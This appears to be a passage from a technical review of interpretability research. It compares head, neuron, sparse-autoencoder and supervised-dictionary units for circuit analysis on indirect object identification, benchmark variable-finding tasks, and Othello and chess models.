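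In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave", these pairs lower attention to "John", as the name "S-inhibition" implies. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", they instead raise attention to "Mary". The head therefore does two slightly different things depending on the order of the names, and the label describes only the first.

Both findings relied on the head circuit, since Wang and colleagues had already identified the layers and token to look at and the heads that use the signal downstream. Kissane and colleagues couldn't build a full IOI circuit out of features, because their dictionaries failed in the layers where the model forms its answer. Reconstructions of layers 1 to 6 left performance about the same, while those of layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads, reduced it noticeably. Reconstructions of layers 9 to 11, which contain the name movers,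 raised performance, but they also changed the model's overall predictions so much that they were probably breaking something.

Kissane and colleagues suggest that the late layers need a separate feature for each name, and that any one name is too rare in the training text for the SAE to learn its feature well. They didn't test this explanation.

### Using features to find heads

In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) used an SAE to decide which heads belong in a circuit. They needed only ten prompts, five of them ordinary IOI prompts. The other five replaced the repeated name with a third one, so there was no correct answer.

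One method averages each attention head's output over the tokens of a prompt and trains a small SAE with 200 features on the results. For each head and prompt, it keeps only the most active feature, called a code. A head whose codes often appear on ordinary prompts but never on altered ones is probably doing something specific to the task, so it goes into the circuit. This typically takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small and requires no ablation.

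O'Neill and Bui tested the method on three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand: IOI, "greater-than" and completing documentation for Python functions. They compared it with a gradient-based ranking of heads, a method that learns which parts to mask, and ACDC, which removes parts of the model one at a time and checks the effect. Their method separated the known circuit's heads from the rest better than all three in almost every test. ACDC did better only on the Python task, when the methods scored connections between heads.

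They also ran the circuits, replacing every other head's output with its value on corrupted prompts:

| Heads left intact | Number of heads | IOI logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 small | 144 | 3.55 |
| Hand-found circuit | 26 | 4.11 |
| Circuit found with the SAE | 40 | 3.62 |
| Random heads outside that circuit | 40 | −2.23 |

The SAE method found a good circuit, but the circuit found by hand is smaller and scores higher. That circuit's 26 heads scored below the full model in the original mean-ablation test but above it in this comparison, so the score depends heavily on what replaces the missing heads.

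For this table, O'Neill and Bui chose the cut-off that best matched the hand-found circuit, which they couldn't do for a behaviour nobody had studied. But they report that the best cut-off was about the same for IOI and the greater-than task, which suggests a fixed value might work. The method could also include heads that respond differently to the two kinds of prompt but don't affect the answer, because it never tests a head's effect.

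O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that people may not be able to interpret the codes. The result is still a circuit of attention heads, and the features only help select those heads.

### Counting across levels

None of these studies plots faithfulness against size for head circuits and feature circuits on the same axes, and such a plot would be hard to read because the numbers of units differ so much. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, or 234 components in total. It has 239,616 MLP neurons, and a modest set of dictionaries, one per layer with about 16,000 features each, has 425,984 features.

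Counting the bits needed to name a circuit's units, as before, doesn't solve the problem. Naming 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes about 95 bits, compared with about 1,400 for 100 features in Pythia-70M. But each of those heads has almost 200,000 weights, and the count leaves out everything the head does with them. The comparison between neurons and features was fairer because both add a single fixed direction in varying amounts, whereas a head can write many different vectors and also determines which token positions it reads from.

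*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares the levels by two properties that don't depend directly on node counts. These are consistency, meaning that the same units matter across examples of a task, and specificity, meaning that the circuit matters more for its own task than for others.

They first select a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples, consisting of the top 10 percent of units by attribution score. The task circuit contains the units that appear in at least half of these. Then

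consistency = average over examples of (units shared with the task circuit / units in the example's circuit)

specificity gap = accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost when ablating other tasks' circuits

If an example's circuit has 20 units and 15 of them are in the task circuit, its consistency is 75 percent. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating other tasks' circuits lowers it by 35 points on average, the specificity gap is 25 points.

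Li and Subramani applied these measures to six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. When they ranked units by integrated gradients, circuits of heads and MLPs had a median consistency of 88.6 percent but an average specificity gap of only 0.7 points. For circuits of MLP neurons, the figures were 3.9 percent and 29.4 points. The contrast was similar when they ranked units with RelP or used mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

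In Gemma-2-2B, they repeated the test with SAE features of the residual stream, ranked by integrated gradients:

| Unit | Units in the model | Average task circuit | Consistency | Specificity gap (% of baseline accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 234 | About 23 | 91–100% | −0.2 |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 2,242 | 9.4% | 29.7 |
| SAE features | 425,984 | 226 | 17.3% | 28.3 |

Features were about as specific as neurons and somewhat more consistent. Most of the gain in consistency came from addition, where neurons scored 4 percent and features scored 41 percent. Dictionaries four times as wide didn't improve consistency on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried them.

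The feature circuits were also ten times smaller than the neuron circuits, and ablating them had a similar effect on accuracy. But the selection rule made the size difference likely. Each example's neuron circuit had about 24,000 units, which was 10 percent of all neurons, while its feature circuit had about 1,100 to 3,100, which was 10 percent of the features with a nonzero score. Neuron circuits cut down to 226 units might have done nearly as well.

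The result for heads and MLPs is weak evidence about heads, because under integrated gradients, Gemma-2-2B's circuits consisted almost entirely of MLPs. The IOI circuit for an example contained, on average, 1.8 heads and 22.2 of the model's 26 MLPs. Any two sets of 22 MLPs chosen from 26 share at least 18, so high consistency was almost guaranteed. Low specificity was too, because circuits this large look much the same for every task, and removing one damages all of them.

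RelP selected more heads, and its specificity gap was 13 to 14 points in the two Gemma models. In the Llama and Qwen models, the gap was close to zero, even though most of the circuits contained more heads than MLPs. Heads may therefore be somewhat more specific than MLPs in some models, but less specific than neurons or features.

The ranking method also affected which units were in a circuit, evidently more than the task did. For the same task, the component circuits from integrated gradients and RelP shared only 23 percent of their combined units. The circuits that integrated gradients produced for two different tasks shared 56 percent.

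### When features can replace heads

Li and Subramani's results show why a feature circuit is harder to build for the IOI task. In Gemma-2-2B, they ablated the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples, and the model still chose the right name every time. Ablating each example's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

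This fits the explanation Kissane and colleagues gave for the poor reconstructions in GPT-2 small's late layers. A name mover head uses the same weights to copy almost any name, such as "Mary" or "John", so one node describes a general rule. A circuit of features needs different nodes for different names, and a list of the features for "Mary" doesn't explain how the model would handle "Priya". Supervised dictionaries built on the same head circuit avoid the problem that individual names are rare by using labels to compute a vector for each name.

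Subject-verb agreement is a much easier case for features because the model only has to carry forward whether the subject is singular or plural, and the same few features can do that for thousands of nouns. The feature circuits that Marks and colleagues found for this task include the outputs of attention layers without identifying individual heads. Features can therefore probably replace heads when the information being moved falls into a few common categories and the dictionaries reconstruct every layer it passes through. When the information could be any of thousands of names, features are more useful for describing what particular heads in a known circuit pass on.

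A feature circuit also has to account for where the heads attend. In IOI, the signal about the repeated name affects the answer by changing where the name mover heads attend. RelP and the transcoder methods hold the attention weights fixed, so they would leave out this S-inhibition step. Kissane and colleagues recovered it by rewriting an attention score in terms of pairs of features, but only for one path between two heads that Wang and colleagues had already found.

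## How close do learned features come to supervised ones on indirect object identification?

On indirect object identification (IOI), SAE features came close to supervised ones only after researchers trained the SAEs on IOI prompts and tuned them for the comparison. SAEs trained on general text did much worse. Wang and colleagues had already found which heads GPT-2 small uses for this task and roughly what those heads pass to one another. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used those findings to compute a supervised dictionary from labelled prompts, then measured how far SAEs fell short of it.

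### A vector for each name and position

Makelov and colleagues describe each prompt by three attributes. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the indirect object (IO) is "Mary", the subject (S) is "John", and the position (Pos) records that the indirect object comes first. If the prompt began "When John and Mary" instead, only Pos would change. If the heads in the circuit use nothing else about the prompt, three vectors should be enough to describe any of their activations:

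a(p) ≈ ā + u(IO = Mary) + u(S = John) + u(Pos = first)

Here a(p) is the activation at one location in the model on prompt p, and ā is the average activation there over all IOI prompts. Each u is a difference between two averages:

u(IO = Mary) = (average of a over prompts whose indirect object is "Mary") − ā

These vectors form a supervised dictionary, because computing them requires a label for every prompt. Makelov and colleagues made dictionaries for the outputs, queries, keys and values of the 26 heads in the circuit. They used 20,000 prompts to compute the dictionaries and another 5,000 to check them. The prompts draw on 216 names, and each dictionary has about 500 vectors. A head attends more strongly to an earlier token when its query at the current token better matches its key at the earlier one, and the value is what the head copies from there.

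An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows how to edit an attribute. Suppose the overall average is (1, 1), the average for prompts with "Mary" as the indirect object is (3, 1), and the average for "Mike" is (1, 4). Then the vector for "Mary" is (2, 0) and the vector for "Mike" is (0, 3). If the activation on some "Mary" prompt is (3.2, 0.5), we swap one vector for the other:

(3.2, 0.5) − (2, 0) + (0, 3) = (1.2, 3.5)

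The model should now continue as if the prompt had mentioned Mike. The edit starts from the real activation rather than its reconstruction, so it leaves the subject, the position and anything the three vectors miss unchanged.

Each vector in these supervised dictionaries always appears at the same strength, while an SAE feature can be weakly or strongly active. A fixed strength suits this task because a name is either in the sentence or not. Averaging also works here because the three attributes vary independently. If "Mary" usually came first in the prompts, the average for "Mary" would include part of the position vector. In such cases, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares.

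The choice of attributes matters. Describing each prompt by its first, second and third names seems just as natural, but a dictionary built from those attributes approximated the model's behaviour poorly. Giving every name one vector for coming first and another for coming second produced nearly the same reconstructions as the simpler scheme. The model's behaviour therefore gives some support to the three attributes, although Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that other descriptions could fit equally well.

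### Are the reconstructions sufficient and necessary?

In the first of three tests, Makelov and colleagues replaced the activations with their reconstructions and measured how much of the usual logit difference, about 3.3 on these prompts, remained. This shows whether the reconstructions are sufficient for the task. To test whether they are necessary, the researchers deleted the reconstruction, leaving only the average activation and the reconstruction error. If the error carries no useful information, this should do as much damage as mean ablation:

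necessity = 1 − |d(mean ablation) − d(deletion)| / |d(mean ablation) − d(no change)|

Here d is the logit difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is 3.3 normally, 0.5 after mean ablation and 0.9 after deletion. The necessity score is then 1 − 0.4 / 2.8, or about 0.86. It falls 0.14 short of 1 because the dictionary left some task information in the error.

They changed groups of heads with the same job at once, such as all the name movers and their backups, to get a stronger effect than changing a single head would. The supervised dictionaries did well on both tests with only three active vectors per activation. They also trained two sets of SAEs, one on the IOI prompts and one on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The SAEs trained on the IOI prompts did significantly but not disastrously worse than the supervised dictionaries, and those trained on OpenWebText did worse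 still.

### How many features does an edit take?

The second test measures control over the model's behaviour. To change "Mary" to "Mike" with a supervised dictionary, we remove one vector and add another. With an SAE, nobody knows in advance which features to change, and the features may not match the three attributes. Makelov and colleagues therefore ran the model on a second prompt that differed only in the attribute they wanted to edit. They then searched for at most k features to remove from the first prompt's activation, or add to it from the second's, to bring the two activations as close together as possible. An exact search would take too long, so they chose the features greedily.

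This procedure favors the SAEs because the search can choose different features for every prompt, while the supervised edit always uses the same two vectors for a given pair of names. An edit counted as successful if the model then predicted the same next word as when the researchers inserted the whole second activation.

| Dictionary | Features changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | One replaced by another | Agreed with the full replacement more than 80 percent of the time |
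| SAE trained on IOI prompts | 2, 4 or 6 | Could edit position, and the indirect object to a small extent |
| SAE trained on general text | Often 32 or more | Needed this many for a noticeable effect, and sometimes failed even at 32 |
| SAE trained on IOI prompts, with random directions | Same test as the ordinary IOI-trained SAEs | Much worse than those SAEs, and about as good as the SAEs trained on general text |

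The test can distinguish very little for the subject, because changing the subject's name often leaves the correct answer unchanged. Making no edit therefore agreed with the full replacement on most prompts. The exception was the name movers' queries, where the SAE features failed.

The last row of the table is a baseline in which Makelov and colleagues froze each feature's direction at its random starting value and trained only the rest of the SAE. The SAEs trained on general text did no better than this baseline, which is a poor result for them. But the baseline isn't entirely random, because its encoder could still learn from IOI prompts which random directions to combine. The SAEs trained on general text had to represent everything that occurs in web text.

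The researchers also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. They weighted each active feature by its share of the reconstruction, with the weights summing to 1. The best edits with task-trained SAEs removed more weight than the supervised edits but left part of the reconstruction in place. With SAEs trained on general text, the removed weight often approached 1. Such an edit shows little control because it replaces nearly the whole reconstruction.

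Makelov and colleagues think that both kinds of SAE learned features for small, overlapping groups of names, which would plausibly explain why changing a name takes so many features. If each name belongs to two groups, swapping one name for another means removing two features and adding two. Each feature also responds to other names, so the list of features in a circuit gives less information about any one name than a supervised vector would.

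### Do the features match the attributes?

The third test asks whether people can describe the features in terms of the three attributes. Makelov and colleagues compared the prompts on which a feature is active with the prompts for which a description holds, such as "the indirect object is Mary". Precision is the share of the feature's active prompts for which the description holds. Recall is the share of the description's prompts on which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

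F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 40 prompts have "Mary" as the indirect object and a feature is active on 50 prompts, including 36 of those 40. Its precision is 0.72, its recall is 0.90, and its F1 score is 0.80. Makelov and colleagues also allowed broader descriptions, such as a name in a particular position, a name's usual gender, or a group of up to 10 names (30 for the SAEs trained on general text).

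Both kinds of SAE had many features with high F1 scores, and the features matched the known roles of the heads. For example, the outputs of the name movers contained features for the name to be copied. One of these was active when the indirect object began with "E". On ordinary web text, it was active just before words beginning with "E" and made them more likely, so the feature seems to work outside the IOI prompts too.

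Keeping only the features with an F1 score of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. But 0.6 is a low threshold for position. If half the prompts have the indirect object first, a feature that is active on every prompt has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for that attribute, so its F1 score is 0.67 even though it carries no information about position. F1 also ignores how strongly a feature is active, so it can underrate features that are weakly active on many prompts and strongly active on the right ones.

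For the SAEs trained on IOI prompts, edits that used only the features with the best F1 scores for an attribute did not do much worse than edits found by the unrestricted search. The SAEs trained on general text again needed many changes. People can describe some of their features in terms of the task, but using those features to change the model's answer was evidently much harder.

The supervised dictionaries pass this test by construction, since each vector stands for exactly one attribute value. Makelov and colleagues therefore used a harder test, whether the dictionaries could explain the connections between heads. A head's attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so if each is a sum of three attribute vectors plus an average, the score is mostly a sum of nine products between attribute vectors. For the name mover L10H0 (head 0 in layer 10), most of these products were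 close to zero. The others paired two subject vectors, two position vectors, or two indirect-object vectors.

The last of these links was unexpected because it lowers L10H0's attention to the correct name. The subject link lowers the head's attention to the wrong name, so only position is left to distinguish the two names. Two other name movers showed no such effect on the correct name. So when its units are supervised vectors, the IOI circuit has sparse connections as well as few units, at least at these heads.

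### Why the SAEs missed some attributes

The same head shows two ways in which an SAE can fail to learn the units the researchers wanted. One is feature occlusion, in which a slightly stronger attribute keeps the SAE from learning features for a weaker one. L10H0's queries contain both the subject and the indirect object, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on these queries with many settings, including dictionaries of up to 8,192 features. They often found features for all the indirect-object names (with an F1 score of at least 0.5), but never for more than 22 of the subject names.

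The supervised vectors for the indirect object are somewhat longer than those for the subject, so Makelov and colleagues suspected that length was the cause. To test this, they used the supervised dictionary to shrink the stronger attribute:

a_α = a − α · u(IO = the prompt's indirect object)

The parameter α sets how much of the indirect-object vector is removed, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. As α increased, newly trained SAEs learned fewer features for the indirect object and more for the subject. The same pattern appeared in a toy dataset where every activation was the sum of a longer and a shorter random vector.

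The training loss probably accounts for part of this. The following calculation doesn't come from Makelov and colleagues. Suppose only one feature can capture a vector of length n. With squared error and a penalty of λ per unit of strength, using that feature at its best strength lowers the loss by (n − λ/2)². If λ is 1, a vector of length 2 lowers the loss by 2.25 and a vector of length 2.4 lowers it by 3.61, so a vector 20 percent longer lowers the loss by about 60 percent more. This doesn't explain why the largest dictionaries, which had room for both sets of names, still missed most of the subjects.

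In the toy dataset, the effect gradually disappeared as the researchers accepted lower F1 scores, so the SAEs may have learned imprecise features for the weaker attribute rather than ignoring it. Either way, a circuit made of such features would show clearly how L10H0 uses the indirect object, but the role of the subject, which matters about as much, would be hidden in error nodes or in features that nobody can label.

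The other failure is feature over-splitting. Position has only two values, so two features should be enough, but the SAEs trained on L10H0's queries learned ten or more. Each was active on a small, mostly separate set of prompts that shared a position and nothing else obvious. SAEs trained with different random seeds or different data learned position features that were more alike than chance would predict, so the splitting is not just a result of fitting noise in one run.

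Makelov and colleagues also found that the training loss can favour splitting even with unlimited data. In a toy dataset of two clusters in 100 dimensions, an SAE with 1,000 suitably chosen random features had a lower total loss than an ideal SAE with one feature per cluster. This is probably because of the scatter within each cluster. Points typically lie about 10 from their cluster's centre, while the centres are only 2 from the origin. Additional features can reconstruct some of this scatter, which affects the loss more than the clusters do.

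Over-splitting adds units to a circuit, since a single yes-or-no attribute takes up ten nodes. Each node is active on only some prompts, so its average effect will look small, and a search that keeps the units with the largest average effects could miss the attribute entirely.

### What better training changed

Makelov and colleagues had warned that they didn't tune their SAEs extensively. In a June 2024 follow-up, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda called their earlier way of choosing SAEs unfair to SAEs. They improved the training procedure and, for each location, chose the SAE whose edits came closest to the target activation. They also tried gated SAEs, which determine separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.

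With these changes, the IOI-trained SAEs almost matched the supervised dictionaries at editing position and the indirect object, even though each edit could exchange only two features. Gated SAEs consistently did better than ordinary ones, although their edits removed more of the activation than the supervised edits did. The comparison excludes the subject because leaving it unedited works almost as well as a supervised edit.

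The researchers then tried TopK SAEs with k, the number of active features, set to 3, because their supervised dictionaries describe each activation with three vectors. These SAEs did better than the gated ones overall, without any tuning, and did worse only for edits to the indirect object that used the features with the highest F1 scores. A workshop paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, has a bolder title than the follow-up's summary, which was that the SAEs "come close to matching" supervised features.

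The published version of the original study, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), now concludes that gated and TopK SAEs are competitive with supervised features in how well they separate the attributes and control the model. So the 2024 finding that SAEs fall well short of supervised dictionaries no longer holds for the best SAEs trained on the task itself.

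This success is limited because the improved SAEs still relied on knowledge of the task. The researchers trained them only on IOI prompts, at locations that Wang and colleagues had identified, and used the edited prompts to choose among the ordinary and gated SAEs. They chose k knowing that there are three attributes. The follow-up therefore shows that SAE training can find the right directions when nearly all the variation in the data comes from the task, but not that a dictionary trained on general text, the kind researchers usually use to build feature circuits, would contain them.

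Good edits also don't mean that the features correspond to the attributes. Editing with only the features that had the best F1 scores worked noticeably less well than the unrestricted search. The SAE features for the indirect object pointed in similar directions to the supervised vectors, but those for position did not, which Makelov and colleagues attribute to splitting. Gated SAEs were better at editing than ordinary SAEs but somewhat less similar to the supervised vectors. The researchers suggest that the activations may have structure that their three attributes don't capture, in which case the supervised dictionary is not a perfect reference either.

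### Supervised dictionaries without a known circuit

Supervised dictionaries are hard to extend to other tasks because someone has to know which attributes matter and where the model represents them. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for locations, but people still have to list the attributes. It takes pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and uses attribution patching to estimate how much each connection in the model contributes to the resulting change in the output. The connections with the largest average estimated contributions show where the model represents that attribute.

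They also let the strength of each supervised vector vary, because most attributes are not simply on or off, and chose the strengths that best reconstruct each activation. To avoid training an SAE for every head, they used SAEs of the residual stream. Such an SAE has to reconstruct the sum of everything that earlier layers have written, so it should have features for whatever important directions an individual head writes.

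On IOI, more than 90 percent of the supervised edits succeeded, while the SAEs could not edit the subject or the order of the names even with 16 feature changes. This resembles the first result for SAEs trained on general text. But applying a residual-stream SAE to the output of a single head puts it at a further disadvantage, because it was never trained on such vectors on their own.

### Supervised directions, coordinates and SAE features on other tasks

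The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which Arora and colleagues used to test RelP, also has a track for finding variables inside a model. This track starts from a hypothesis about the steps the model goes through, then tests whether a chosen set of units carries the result of one of those steps.

In two-digit addition, for example, the hypothesis is that the model works out whether to carry a one. It should carry for "17+25=" but not for "30+47=". Mueller and colleagues run the model on the first sum but set the chosen units to their values from the second. If those units represent only the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the answer the hypothesis predicts.

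They compared several ways of dividing the residual stream into units. One was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labels to learn new directions for each variable. For the others, they took existing units, either SAE features or single coordinates of the stream, and used labels only to train a mask that selects some of them. As a baseline, they swapped the whole vector. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over its layers:

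| Variable | Supervised directions (DAS) | Single coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the correct answer, simple multiple choice | 94 | 86 | 80 | 77 |
| Position of the correct answer, simple multiple choice | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Letter of the correct answer, easy science questions | 88 | 85 | 74 | 68 |
| Position of the correct answer, easy science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
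| A city's continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| A city's country | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| A city's language | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| Carrying a one in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

SAE features scored lower than single coordinates in every row, and also for all eight variables in Gemma-2-2B. When we compare each method's best layer instead of the average, SAE features beat single coordinates for three of the sixteen combinations of model and variable, all in Gemma-2-2B and by one point each. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons, a term they use for coordinates of any hidden vector, including the residual stream. On subject-verb agreement, circuits of such coordinates were far larger than circuits of SAE features.

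The two results are compatible because the MIB score doesn't depend on how many units the mask selects. A variable spread over a thousand coordinates can score as well as one concentrated in a single feature, if swapping those coordinates doesn't change anything else. The benchmark therefore doesn't support the idea that SAE features separate variables more cleanly, but it isn't evidence against the claim that they make smaller circuits. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, public collections not trained for these tasks, so the result fits what Makelov and colleagues found for general-text SAEs.

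Some of the low scores may reflect a wrong hypothesis about the model. On addition, every method scored near chance in Gemma-2-2B. Mueller and colleagues think the models may not represent the carry as a separate variable, or may not represent it linearly. If the carry is not a separate variable, no choice of units could score well.

MIB includes IOI too, but reports no SAE score for it. In that test, Mueller and colleagues looked for the subject's name and position in the outputs of GPT-2 small's four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They measured how far the logit difference after each swap was from the one their hypothesis predicted, so lower is better. Supervised directions and single coordinates nearly tied on position, at 2.20 and 2.22, but supervised directions did better on the name, at 2.08 against 2.35. Swapping whole heads did worse on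 both, at 2.45 and 2.82, so even these few heads mix the two kinds of information.

More flexible methods have since improved on these scores. In a competition based on MIB, entries that used non-linear functions or small neural networks during training did substantially better at locating variables (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). Supervised dictionaries, DAS and SAEs all represent a variable as one or more directions, which may not suit some variables. But a more flexible function can more easily produce the expected answers in ways the model itself doesn't use, so a higher score from one is weaker evidence about how the model computes.

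## What do board-game models with a known hidden state show?

Together, the SAE features in these models encode most of the board, but few squares have an accurate feature of their own. Many neurons in one of the models follow simple rules that people can read. Researchers haven't scored features and neurons on the same test, so the board games don't yet show which are better circuit units.

Board-game models have the advantage that the right variables are known in advance. The rules determine what is on every square after every move, so researchers can check a unit against the true state without first finding a circuit, which they had to do for indirect object identification. When Mueller and colleagues looked for a carried one in addition, by contrast, a low score could mean either that the units were bad or that the model doesn't represent the carry.

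### Learning the board from a list of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue games of Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model has eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its only input is the list of squares played, and it learned from 20 million games of random legal moves.

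On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorization can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on games with all four openings was 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict each square's state from the model's activations. A probe with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7 percent of squares wrong, but a linear probe never got below 20 percent. They also edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so the model uses this information.

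The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict whether a disc was black or white. Later researchers found that the model instead represents discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "theirs" on White's, so reading its color requires combining ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. With relative labels, linear probes are right on more than 99 percent of squares.

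Even when the board is known, a model may not track it consistently. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) cite earlier work showing that a copy of Othello-GPT trained on championship games sometimes predicts different moves after two openings that lead to the same board. The copy trained on random games, which most work on units uses, doesn't have this problem.

### Scoring a dictionary against the board

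In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) evaluated SAEs on Othello-GPT and a chess model of the same design. The chess model learned from 16 million human games in standard notation ("1. e4 e5 2. Nf3") and predicts a legal move 99.8 percent of the time. For each of the two models, they trained over 500 SAEs on the residual stream after layer 6, using four training methods and either 4,096 or 8,192 features per SAE.

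They defined a list of yes-or-no board properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3". With 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, chess has 768 of these, and Othello has 128. To turn a feature into a yes-or-no classifier, they counted it as active when its strength exceeded some fraction t of its maximum:

φᵢ,ₜ(x) = 1 if fᵢ(x) > t · fᵢᵐᵃˣ, and 0 otherwise

The first score, coverage, measures how well the best single feature matches each property:

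coverage = average over properties g of [ highest F1(φᵢ,ₜ, g) over all features i and thresholds t ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a white knight stands on f3 in 300 of 1,000 positions. One feature is active in 200 positions, and the knight is on f3 in 190 of them. The feature's precision is 190/200 = 0.95, its recall is 190/300 = 0.63, and its F1 score is 0.76. If no other feature has a higher F1 score for this property, 0.76 is the property's score in the average.

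The second score, board reconstruction, lets features work together. Using 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues labelled each feature with every property it detects with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted the board from those labels:

predicted g = 1 if any feature labelled with g is active, and 0 otherwise

reconstruction = average over positions of F1(predicted board, true board)

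The scores cover only occupied squares. In chess, they also exclude pieces that haven't moved from their starting squares, because the length of the game so far is enough to guess where those are. An SAE from the chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction with unmoved pieces included and 0.01 without them.

These are the best scores for the two games:

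| Score | SAE on the trained model | SAE on a model with random weights | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

The random-weights column shows that the SAEs found something the models had learned, not just patterns in the lists of moves. The linear probes were trained with labels, but they show that the models contained board information the SAEs missed.

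An appendix to the same paper gives lower best scores for the chess board than those above, 0.67 for reconstruction and 0.41 for coverage, without explaining the difference. Cao and colleagues reran the Othello scoring and found that coverage can't exceed 0.667, because the code averages over 192 properties but doesn't score the 64 that concern empty squares. If the 0.52 came from the same code, the average over the other 128 properties would be 0.78, and Othello's gap between coverage and reconstruction would shrink from 0.43 to 0.17.

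Scores also vary a great deal between properties. Karvonen and colleagues tested chess concepts that matter for strategy, and these are some of the coverage scores:

| Property | Linear probe | Best SAE feature | Best SAE feature, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Which squares are legal to move to | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
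| A fork of major pieces is available | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned to its king | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The check feature is a clear success. The queen feature looks nearly as good, but an SAE trained on a model with random weights does almost as well, probably because whether a player still has a queen depends so much on how far the game has gone. Forks and pins score poorly even with a linear probe, so the model may not represent them linearly, in which case we shouldn't expect an SAE to find them.

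### Why reconstruction can be high when coverage is low

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap to features that detect configurations of several squares, such as "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3". The feature in this example has high precision for a knight on f3, because the knight is there whenever the feature is active. But its recall is low, because many positions have a knight on f3 and no pawn on e4.

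In the invented example, suppose three features each detect a different configuration that includes the knight. Each is active in 100 of the 300 positions with the knight, with no overlap and no mistakes. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third, so its F1 score is 0.5, which is also the property's contribution to coverage. Reconstruction counts the knight as present when any of the three is active, which is always correct, so the same dictionary scores 1 on reconstruction for this property.

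Coverage is a better guide to the likely size of a circuit. If a move depends on the knight being on f3, a circuit built from this dictionary needs three nodes for that one fact, and only one of them will appear in any given board position. Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in their SAEs, which split the position of a name among ten or more features.

The training objective probably encourages such configurations. The following rough calculation doesn't come from Karvonen and colleagues. Suppose the model represents two squares as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. A dictionary with one feature per square has a sparsity penalty of 2. A dictionary with a single feature for the combination can rebuild the same vector with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so its penalty is 29 percent lower. If the two squares often occur together and the dictionary has room for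 the combination, training will favour it, even though the model itself may use the squares separately.

### Nine features out of 180

An experiment from early 2024 had a result much less favorable to SAEs. The researchers trained their own Othello model and an SAE with 1,024 features on the residual stream of layer 6. They looked for features that identified whether a given square was empty, held the player's own disc or held the opponent's. Linear probes did this well for 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state, but single SAE features did so for only nine.

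A feature counted as successful if its AUROC was above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen position where the description is true gets a higher score than one where it is false, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All nine successful features detected whether a square was empty. This is the easiest of the three questions because it depends only on whether anyone has played there, while a disc's owner can change many times.

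Several choices made the test hard to pass. The model was weaker than the original Othello-GPT, making illegal moves 5 percent of the time instead of 0.01 percent. The SAE was trained on four passes over 100,000 games, about 21 million activations, while Karvonen and colleagues used 300 million. It also used the same weights for encoding and decoding, which critics thought could hurt it. When the researchers used separate weights and also tried earlier layers, the count rose to 33 of 180, with most of the gain in the middle layers.

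The figure of nine out of 180 is out of date, but the improved figure is still only 18 percent. A weak model can't be the whole explanation, because another team reported very similar results with SAEs on the original Othello-GPT.

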